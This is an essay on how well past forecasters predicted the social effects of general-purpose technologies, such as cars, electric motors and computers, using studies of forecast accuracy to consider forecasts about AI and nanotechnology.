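# How foreseeable the social consequences of general-purpose technologies are: AI, nanotechnology and earlier cases compared

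## What it means to foresee a technology's consequences

A general-purpose technology has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Over decades such technologies change where people live, what work they do and how they travel, and governments, companies and scholars have often tried to predict these changes. Some of their forecasts were very good and some were badly wrong. Since about 2000, much of the more ambitious forecasting has been about artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology, in forms that nobody had built when the forecasting began.

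### The marks of a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s. The US National Science Board's short summary, *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), gives the common version of the three defining features: wide use, continuing technical improvement, and a capacity to enable innovation in the sectors that apply the technology.

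Steam power has all three, though it took a long time to acquire them. The improvement is easiest to see in coal use. Before James Watt patented his engine in 1769, Thomas Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal for a given amount of work. For the same work, Watt's engines needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. These figures come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), which tries to measure how much steam added to British growth and when.

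Steam power spread slowly in Britain, matching water power only in 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent. Steam engines then made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming used hardly any. Later inventions based on steam included the railway and the steamship. Crafts puts steam's main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine (the lag for electricity in America was about 40 years). Steam accounted for two-fifths of the growth in British labour productivity between 1850 and 1870, according to *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009).

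Economists disagree about which features define a general-purpose technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, list six, one of which is that the technology has no close substitute. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject that one because gas and electricity competed for the household market in the 1930s, yet everybody still counts electricity as a general-purpose technology. Both groups accept that these technologies begin crude and narrow and become general-purpose by degrees, which matters more for forecasting. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, with no obvious date in between when it began to.

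Anyone who forecast the effects of the computer in 1950 had to do so before it had the features of a general-purpose technology. People sometimes spot a technology's potential early. Bekar and colleagues think this happened with nanotechnology and biotechnology, whereas the rise of the computer and the Internet came as a surprise. Potential alone is a weak guide, however. Hydrogen fuel cells also had many of the right features, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread.

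### Four questions, and the case of the car

A forecast about a technology may address whether anyone can build it (feasibility); when they will (timing); who will use it, how widely and how fast (uptake); or what that use will do to society (consequences). People often confuse these questions, and a forecaster who gets one right tends to get credit for the others. The car illustrates the difference well, because many people got the earlier questions right but were wrong about the consequences.

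By 1900 cars were already on the road, so nobody needed to argue about whether they were feasible. That year Colonel Albert Pope, then the leading American manufacturer of bicycles and cars, announced that the automobile would "in time be the universal means of transportation". Pope had cars to sell and gave no date, but he was right that they would be widely adopted. Flink, in *Car Culture*, found that by 1903 the belief that cars would soon replace horses was commonplace. The sceptics were wrong, including one writer in *Lippincott's Magazine* who doubted that motor vehicles would spread widely in America because Americans loved horses.

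The same enthusiasts expected the car to clean up the cities, where horse manure was a real problem. Health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated in 1900 that the city's 15,000 horses produced enough manure in a year to cover an acre to a height of 175 feet and breed sixteen billion flies, and flies carried typhoid. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*, a history from the 1970s, collects these figures and the hopes people based on them. *Scientific American* described the motor vehicle as noiseless or nearly so, and expected an almost incalculable gain in public health when it replaced the horse. In 1908 the journalist Harold Bolce blamed diseases spread mainly by horse manure for 20,000 deaths a year in New York, and estimated that keeping horses in the city cost about $100 million a year.

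The car's enthusiasts were right about the harm it would remove, but they assumed it would bring none of its own. At first, the streets became cleaner, flies declined, and goods moved faster and more cheaply. But as the number of cars kept rising, New York and Los Angeles got smog.

In July 1908, the British House of Lords debated motor cars (Hansard, 1908). One peer had counted 932 motor accidents and 215 deaths in the newspapers for 1907, but he most wanted Parliament to address the dust that cars threw up from unsealed roads onto cottages and market gardens. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) had also identified dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, replied that Britain had roughly 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles, that the accidents were few for the distance they covered, and that better road surfaces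 would soon deal with the dust. The critic thought resurfacing impracticable, but sealed roads did solve the problem, as Montagu had predicted.

The two men's figures together give roughly two deaths a year for every thousand vehicles, so the car's gravest consequence had already been counted in 1908. The Lords had no sense, however, of how many vehicles there would be. *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that cars, and the way of life organised around them, have killed 60 to 80 million people since their invention and now cause one death in 34. This is a broad count from a review that sets out to catalogue harms, but the dust would look trivial beside even a much smaller figure. A forecast of consequences therefore depends on a forecast of uptake, and a small error in predicting uptake can produce a very large error in predicting consequences.

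It also helps to separate direct effects from effects of effects. A direct effect follows from the use of the machine, as when cars replaced horses and so got rid of their manure. Effects of effects come about when people rearrange their lives in response. Because the car made long journeys easy, families moved to suburbs, where they then needed a car to reach anything. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a smaller and better-measured case. When engines become more efficient, each mile costs less, so people drive more, and the extra driving cancels up to a third of the fuel saving. Predicting this requires knowledge of drivers as well as engines.

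Smog went unforeseen for a different reason. It is a fairly direct effect of exhaust gases, and predicting it required no guess about drivers' behavior except that they would drive. But nobody knew the chemistry until the 1950s, when Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in Los Angeles how car emissions turn into smog. So some consequences go unforeseen because the science is missing, and others because nobody can tell how people will react.

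### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a dilemma that people still cite. While a technology is young, society can control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

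Smog fits this closely. In 1908 a government could have shaped the car easily, because there were few cars, the industry was small, and no city depended on them. But nobody could have given smog as a reason, because nobody knew about it. By the time Haagen-Smit had explained it, millions of people in Los Angeles drove to work, and carmakers and oil companies had a great deal to lose from regulation. Resistance had begun much earlier, when Montagu warned in the Lords debate that drastic legislation would hurt workers and investors in a growing trade.

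The dilemma explains why early forecasts are so valuable and so often wrong. A warning in 1908 could have changed engines, fuels or the layout of cities with little effort, whereas the same warning in 1960 could only start a long fight. But the evidence that would have made the earlier warning credible came from mass use, which had not happened yet. Early forecasters have little to go on because a technology's effects depend on products that nobody has designed and habits that nobody has formed.

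Societies have controlled some technological harms since the 1970s, so this does not hold in its strongest form, which would mean they never can. *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes between types of risk. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, through known pollutants or known waste, and regulators can foresee that much without understanding the technology in detail. They usually act late, for example after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they do act. The rare disasters of nuclear power and civil aviation were hard to calculate in advance, but control worked because a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment and almost everyone agreed that the danger called for heavy precautions.

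According to the same article, harm is hard to foresee when it works through an unknown mechanism, as with smog, or depends mostly on how people respond, as with smartphones. Another difficulty arises when one name covers a loose collection of methods and aims. People then argue about the name, and a rule aimed at it covers harmless things and misses dangerous ones. The article lists both artificial intelligence and nanotechnology as such names.

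Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and stopping any one of them from becoming too entrenched to change, rather than trying harder to forecast. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about these remedies. On this approach, a forecaster need not name the particular harm. It can be enough to know how similar decisions have turned out before and to notice which choices would be hard to reverse. People have some chance of meeting this standard, which is lower than predicting smog in 1908.

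### Nanotechnology and AI

"Nanotechnology" has two meanings, and arguments about its future go wrong when people switch between them. In the broad sense, it covers research and products involving structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Most of these are materials and coatings, which companies already sell. The open questions are how widely they will be used and what effects they will have, such as whether some very small particles are toxic.

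Atomically precise manufacturing, which many writers call molecular manufacturing, is a proposal to use nanoscale machines to guide chemical reactions and build large products with each atom in its intended place. Nobody has built such a system. Whether it is feasible is disputed, and every claim about its timing, uptake or consequences depends on whether it is. Improved coatings are also called nanotechnology, but their existence is very little evidence that atomically precise manufacturing is possible, and a forecast about one is not a forecast about the other.

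AI, by contrast, already exists as products, and the terms for it describe how far it might advance. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effect rather than its ability, and means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

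A forecast date for advanced AI covers only feasibility and timing. A date for transformative AI covers all four questions, since the AI must exist, people must use it widely, and that use must change society on a huge scale. The two dates could be far apart. Watt's engine of 1769 was a great technical advance, but on Crafts's figures, someone who dated the economic transformation from the patent would have been about 80 years early. Transformative AI could also come first, if AI that fell short of people at much intellectual work still changed the economy enough.

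Writers on the long-term future have paired AI and nanotechnology since about 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay on the dangers of both and of genetic engineering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the pair more systematically in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. The paper treats "nanotech systems and machine intelligence" as radically transforming technologies. In its molecular nanotechnology scenario, someone with bad intentions releases self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which consume or poison the living world. In its AI scenario, the builders of a superintelligence give it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a calculating machine.

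Both examples are extreme, and Bostrom offers them as possibilities to take seriously, without claiming that either is likely. He argues that people learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which fails for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. The car's harms became clear through use, and governments could then reduce them, late and at some expense. But if a technology could destroy civilisation on its first serious failure, people need to foresee the danger before it causes harm, because they may not get a second attempt.

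## How past forecasts scored, field by field

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely to arrive before the century ended, so people could later count how many had arrived on time.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities separately mark each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true. A 3 meant that the prediction had not come true yet but still might, a 4 meant that it was just wrong, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. This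 rule was fairly strict, since a forecast failed if seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3.

About 45% of the forecasts passed in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The best-rated forecasts included "Pervasive business use of computers", and the worst included human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

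Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine groups, which included materials, defence, aerospace, health, transport and the environment. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other eight groups.

Andy Hines, who teaches futures studies at the University of Houston, found the panel's overall figure surprisingly low and scored the list again himself. He judged that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened by the turn of the century, which agrees well with the panel's count of clear successes, and that another 25% had come close. Counting those near misses as successes would mean that Kahn and Wiener got almost three-quarters right.

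Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than either figure warrants. They wrote, a little oddly, that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates in the list, and also that the book was not trying to predict anything in particular. But they followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that this means chances of roughly 17% to 83%, so they must have put the main list above 83%. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question are typically right 70 to 80% of the time.

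### Why computing was easier

Albright attributes the gap between fields to the steady trends that computing and communications already had in 1967. Machines were getting more capable and cheaper every year, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what people would be able to afford. Falling costs also helped to sustain the trend, because cheaper experimenting led more people to learn the technology and improve it. Hibernation had no such trend to extend, and neither does a technology that nobody has built, such as atomically precise manufacturing.

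Other evidence supports this. In the 1990s, several authors predicted the military technology of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned vehicles and electronic warfare. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that experts rated the accuracy of these predictions at 0.76 on average. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about technologies meant to have physical effects. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found higher accuracy for computers and for autonomous and robotic technologies, but could not explain it from the data.

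The 0.76 is the average of the experts' marks for accuracy, so it does not necessarily mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. The experts also gave these marks about two years before 2020. Another figure, that 89% of the forecasts named lines of research that had materialised or still looked promising, includes forecasts that had not come true. The comparison between information and physical technologies is more reliable, because any leniency in the marking probably raised the scores of both groups.

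I would put the advantage for information technologies down as the best-supported result in this literature, with one reservation.

The forecasts Albright assessed were for 2000 and those Kott and Perconti assessed were for 2020, both within the long period in which computing became steadily cheaper. The studies' results may therefore reflect the unusual regularity of one technology more than a general rule about information.

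Progress that looks regular over decades can be uneven from year to year. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracked the best available performance of electronic components over time, using about 1.74 million records from distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities studied in detail, 78% of the episodes of substantial improvement lasted a single year. In the three years that began with a jump, the jump supplied on average 79% of the total gain. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict jumps in 204 capabilities, and adding data on competitors and the range of products on sale did not improve on predictions from each capability's own past record. So a forecaster can do well by extending a thirty-year trend and still have little idea which component will improve next year. Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts were mostly extensions of long trends,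 stated broadly enough that they did not depend on which component improved.

### Forecasts outside technology

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a larger study from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and several United Nations reports. Mullins's team found 761 specific enough to assess and established what had happened for 435.

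Mullins marked timing as well as substance. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval on either side of the predicted date. If someone in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Where a forecast gave its own range of dates, she used that instead. About 35% of the 435 succeeded, and the rate varied by field:

| Field | Successes | Rate |
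|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56 of 135 | 41.5% |
| Natural resources | 10 of 25 | 40.0% |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 36.7% |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31.3% |
| Environment | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 18.7% |

Economic forecasts scored worst, and the economy is the field in this table closest to the social consequences of technology. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general, so Mullins could not tell whether the economy is harder to predict or forecasters had used a weaker method on it.

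The same difficulty affects her comparison of methods. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and expert forecasts only 16%, which fits Albright's account. But almost all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study. They may have failed because experts are poor forecasters, or because the questions in that study were unusually speculative.

Success rates seemed not to depend on the time horizon. Forecasts ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, those 11 to 20 years ahead 33%, and longer ones 36%. But the allowance for error grew with the horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out and still succeed, while a thirty-year forecast could be nine years out. Fye and colleagues, who included shorter forecasts, found that the horizon did affect accuracy.

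*The Year 2000* scored 12 out of 32 in this study, or 37.5%. Mullins drew on the whole book, not only its list of a hundred, so her figure does not contradict Albright's. Three graders using different rules scored Kahn and Wiener between about 37% and 49%, which is reassuring.

### Lenient and strict marking

Graders have disagreed much more about futurists as a group. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022), then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked whether the poor reputation of long-range forecasting justified dismissing forecasts about advanced AI. He had a small firm, Arb Research, grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for something other than being right about the future. Arb left out their fiction, searched about a third of their non-fiction,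 and graded each prediction as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous/near miss.

For predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Karnofsky reports success rates of 44% for Asimov, 47% for Clarke and 32% for Heinlein. He thought Asimov impressive because so many of his correct predictions were not obvious. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky was not impressed by Heinlein, whose correct predictions included the impossibility of time travel.

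A software engineer reached a much harsher conclusion after grading a different group of futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and taking their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got about 3%, and the business author Patrick Dixon got 10%, the highest score among those whose predictions were specific enough to grade.

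Karnofsky and the critic disagree partly because they score near misses differently. Karnofsky leaves them out of his percentages, along with ambiguous predictions, while the critic counts them as misses. If every prediction in Arb's middle category counted as a failure, Asimov would fall to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Those rates are still several times Kurzweil's 7%, so this difference in scoring explains only a little of the gap.

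More of the difference in scores comes from deciding what counts as a prediction. Arb gave credit for some statements that something "may well" happen, which the critic would have excluded because no outcome could make them false. The critic also did not score some forecasts that an existing trend would continue. The forecasters differed too. Kurzweil made bold, dated claims about particular products, which are easy to get wrong, while much of what Clarke wrote concerned the engineering of rockets.

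Kurzweil's record shows how much a score can depend on which predictions are assessed and how they are scored. According to Hines, Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong. Volunteers who assessed his 1999 predictions about 2019 rated 52% of them flatly false, and rated almost three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true. Karnofsky considers this result, together with a better one for 2009, somewhere between mediocre and fine. The critic objects that the volunteers' totals added up individual votes. If the votes on each prediction are averaged first, only 3 of the 105 predictions are rated true and 32 false.

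Karnofsky and the critic also use track records for different purposes. Karnofsky accepts that forecasters were overconfident but asks whether they could say interesting things that had a reasonable chance of being right. He wants to show that forecasts about AI deserve attention, and a hit rate near a half on difficult questions is enough for that. The critic wants to know which methods work, and argues that a hit rate on vague statements doesn't justify trusting precise ones. Most of the futurists in the critic's sample extended exponential trends without understanding what drove them. Dixon, for example, correctly predicted that phone lines would become cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them.

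The critic seems right on this last point, which limits the usefulness of Albright's advice to look for steady trends. Dixon identified the trend correctly but misjudged what people would do with cheap communication, which he could not have predicted from the price of a phone line.

### Forecasts of effects

The most direct evidence is quite old. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped little, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

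Arb's data, from a later period, provide a check on Wise. Arb's scorers recorded whether each prediction concerned only what a technology could do, or how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all the predictions and for the purely technical ones, so the totals for the rest can be found by subtraction. The table omits ambiguous predictions and near misses, as his percentages do.

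| Writer | What technology could do | Interaction with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did worse on the second kind, including Heinlein, who did not do well on the first. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the scorers had to judge which kind each prediction was. Still, Wise found the same pattern with different forecasters, a different period and different judges.

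Muehlhauser came to a similar view from his own reading in the history of technology, though in his short essay *Futurism's Track Record* he calls it an impression and says a systematic survey would be better. He thinks educated opinion at any given time greatly underestimates what will become feasible. In his view, futurists judge feasibility far better, so long as they do not grossly violate known physics, but they tend to expect things too early. He also thinks they show little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which feasible technologies will make commercial sense.

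The claim about timing appears to conflict with Mullins and with Fye and colleagues, who found forecasts as likely to be too late as too early. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Mullins calculated the error by subtracting the predicted date from the date when the event happened. A forecast of something that has never happened, such as human hibernation, would therefore be left out of the average, however over-optimistic it was.

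In business, early forecasts of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the Internet misjudged uptake, according to the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The forecasters did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects, in which each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. IBM lost the personal computer market, and AT&T never controlled the mobile phone or the Internet. Both companies knew a great deal about the technology, which fits Wise's finding that expertise was not much help. Kahn and Wiener, who knew less, correctly predicted pervasive business use of computers, but they did not have to say which machines businesses would use or who would make money from them.

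### How far to trust the scores

Muehlhauser looked for a study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided the main pitfalls and found none. His second review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), is rather discouraging about what anyone can learn from the existing studies, including the one he had commissioned.

Vagueness is the most obvious problem. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easier to check than a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, since nobody said how reliable they had to be. Mullins's team needed at least moderate interpretation for 41% of the forecasts it checked. One of them, from 1964, predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. Because the bazooka had been in service since 1942, the researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast.

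Small differences in wording can also change what is being forecast. Mullins treats a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as fulfilled, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then failed. The first is about feasibility and the second about uptake. A list with more forecasts of the first kind will score better, even if the forecasters had no more foresight.

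Judges also know how things turned out, which can make a loose prediction look like a good one. Heinlein wrote that a giant radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, citing autopilots and a military command aircraft. A reader who thought it was a plain miss objected in the comments on Karnofsky's essay, and the person who had collected the data accepted the objection and changed the mark to ambiguous. The choice between ambiguous and miss affects the score, because Karnofsky's rule counts misses but leaves out ambiguous predictions.

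Hindsight affects judgements of difficulty too. Decades after the predictions were made, Albright's experts had to decide whether each was remarkable, and Arb's markers had to guess how far each departed from what people believed at the time. A simple poll of informed people in 1967 on the same hundred innovations would have been a useful comparison, but nobody took one. Mullins found that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser does not find her model of a guess convincing.

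Tests of forecasting software now have a similar problem. Researchers often ask a language model about events that have already happened and limit its search to pages dated before the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) shows that later information still gets through, for example when someone has updated an old page, and makes the model look much more accurate than it is. Researchers can try to fix this by using frozen copies of the web, but nobody can do the equivalent for a panel of experts who have lived through the period.

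Scores also depend on which forecasts are counted. Mullins could not establish the outcome for 43% of her assessable forecasts, and those she could check may have been easier or harder than the rest. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay suspected that science-fiction writers with absurd ideas about the future were less likely to become one of the Big Three. If so, choosing famous writers would have selected for some accuracy.

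The most serious weakness of this evidence for judging social consequences is how little of it is about them. Kahn and Wiener's list consists of technical innovations, and Kott and Perconti studied military equipment. Mullins's categories include population and the economy, but very few of those forecasts concern a particular technology's effect on either. That leaves Wise's study and the second column of the table from Arb's data, which is little evidence for a conclusion that most people in the field seem to accept.

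The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run better-designed studies on social questions, in which experts gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a country's defence spending would rise or fall. Accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead, although Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than people often suggest. Tetlock's questions came with a fixed set of possible answers, whereas the hardest part of foreseeing a technology's consequences is often thinking of the right question.

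An accuracy score does not count that kind of failure. Smog did not count against anyone who wrote about cars in 1908, because nobody had made a forecast about it. Researchers who try to detect new scientific topics use the critical success index, which does count omissions. It divides the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, false alarms and events that nobody predicted. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a 2020 study of about 100,000 research communities, with forecasts three years ahead. The forecasts passed the target index of 25% in six of nine scientific fields.

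The same 2026 paper proposes that forecasters seal their predictions in advance and let others judge them later, which would remove most of the problems with hindsight and selection. The paper studies how research topics grow over a few years, and a database can list every topic that emerged. No such list exists for a technology's effects on society, and judges might have to wait thirty years to score a sealed forecast of those effects.

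## Electricity and computers, whose effects took decades to appear

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Someone checking forecasts about them thirty years later would have found most American factory machines still running on steam or water power. The large gains in output came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow gains from computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), and economists have argued ever since about whether the two cases show a pattern forecasters can rely on.

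### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes metal shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor, with leather belts carrying their motion to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

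The first electrified factories kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor turned the old shafts and belts for 1,200 looms. The mill gained access to cheap water power from a dam upriver, but very little changed inside the building. Simply substituting electricity for steam also could not save much money. Fuel made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, and even the better electric systems of the 1890s typically saved only 20 to 25 per cent of the coal, which is less than 1 per cent of total cost.

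Those better systems used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a manager could shut down one department while the others kept working. "Unit drive" came next and put a separate motor on each machine. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. They calculated correctly that it would need more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much. A group's machines seldom all worked hard at once, so a shared motor needed only enough power for their average load, while separate motors each had to meet their own machine's peak.

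But the arithmetic left out the main benefit. Without shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the cleared space, light the room properly and extend the building without stopping production. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected factories' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same machinery, floor space and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so his figures may be too high.

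National figures showed nothing of the kind for another two decades. Devine's article gives the share of factory machine power that came from electric motors, and two indexes of manufacturing productivity in which 1879 equals 100:

| Year | Electric share of machine power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
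| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electricity supplied more than half of the power used in manufacturing, yet output per unit of capital had fallen for twenty years. Over the next ten years, output per unit of capital rose by half and output per hour rose by more than 70 per cent. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries.

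Manufacturers were slow to adopt unit drive, partly because they were reluctant to scrap old plants that still worked. Machine tools had also been designed for belts. One engineer called in 1904 for a complete redesign around the motor, but a 1928 textbook reported only a trend in that direction. Cheap power from central stations also came late. Factories bought the electricity for only 36 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909, compared with 57 per cent by 1919.

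David and Wright do not credit the whole productivity surge to electricity. War stopped mass immigration from Europe after 1914, and new laws then kept it low. By the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively and workers changed jobs less often, which suited the new factories because an unreliable worker could disrupt a continuous flow of production. Even an engineer who fully understood unit drive in 1900 could not have predicted the size of the gains without foreseeing the war and the immigration laws.

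### What people expected of electricity

Some forecasts of electricity's effects were good. At a meeting of electrical engineers in 1895, one speaker expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials once motors had cleared the space overhead. By 1912 engineers thought this too obvious to mention. David notes that far-sighted engineers around 1900 expected electricity to transform factories, shops and homes. They were right, although only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899, and the share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

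Other forecasters tended to predict adoption correctly but expect it too soon. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still explaining that the choice between driving machines in groups and giving each its own motor depended on the factory.

Electric motors had trouble competing with established steam engines on energy costs, so early hopes for them were more social than economic. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*, describes the expectation that they would undo centralised industry and revive small businesses and craft shops. This was the most ambitious social forecast, and it was largely wrong, though the reasoning was good. Small steam engines wasted far more fuel than large ones, which favoured big factories, and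 small electric motors removed that handicap.

In the United States, however, electricity became the power source for mass production. Bekar and colleagues trace a chain from unit drive to Henry Ford's assembly line, then to the family car and the suburb. No one could have predicted the last step from the properties of a motor.

The forecast about small businesses was more accurate in Japan. During the 1920s two large companies set out to dominate the Japanese match market, but small factories survived by buying match-making machines that small electric motors could drive. Small weaving firms earned about as much from electrification as large ones did. The motor and the technical reasoning were the same in both countries, but Japan had many small workshops that had not yet mechanised, so cheap power in small amounts was worth more there. Forecasting the motor's social effect therefore required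 knowing the local economy as well as the technology.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had been buying computers for about three decades, yet output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

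David answered that someone in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generated electric current. Firms had installed a new technology in organisations built for the old one. There were also fewer computers in use than people supposed. David and Wright report that computers supplied about 0.5 per cent of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 18.4 per cent in 1992. They estimated that the economy of the late 1980s was computerised to about the same degree as American factories had been electrified at the start of the century.

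In their account, the personal computer had much in common with group drive. In the mid-1980s it displaced machines built for a single job, such as word processors, because it was more flexible and easier to upgrade. Many companies then used it as a terminal for their existing mainframe. Staff produced better-looking documents and more reports, but the organisation of work hardly changed. Some benefits also did not show up in the statistics. An airline that began taking bookings at any hour, for example, served its customers better, but its measured output did not rise.

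The gains did come in the mid-1990s, when growth in output per hour in American business rose from about 1.5 per cent a year to nearly 3 per cent, where it stayed until about 2004. David had given a reason to expect such gains five years before they began, when many people thought computers had disappointed. But the surge lasted only about a decade, while David and Wright regard the 1920s as the start of an era of fast growth that ran into the 1970s. The economist Robert Gordon considers the computer's contribution a one-off.

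In 1967, Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere. The same year Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but by the 1990s computers could do few of the things he had in mind. DeSantis (2024), in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, cites Minsky's forecast as an example of the over-optimism that surrounds new inventions. Kahn and Wiener's forecast was about uptake and Minsky's was about feasibility and timing, so neither covered the effects of computers on society.

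David and Wright did make a forecast of that kind, based on the dynamo. Just as motors had moved from the ceiling into individual machines, they expected computing to move into specialised devices that people would hold, wear on belts or have sewn into their clothes. They expected these devices to be networked and, because each served a specific task, to raise measured productivity more directly than the personal computer had. They were right that people would carry networked devices, as billions now do. But the device that spread, the smartphone, is a general-purpose computer, and contrary to their forecast, American productivity growth slowed during the years when people were buying it.

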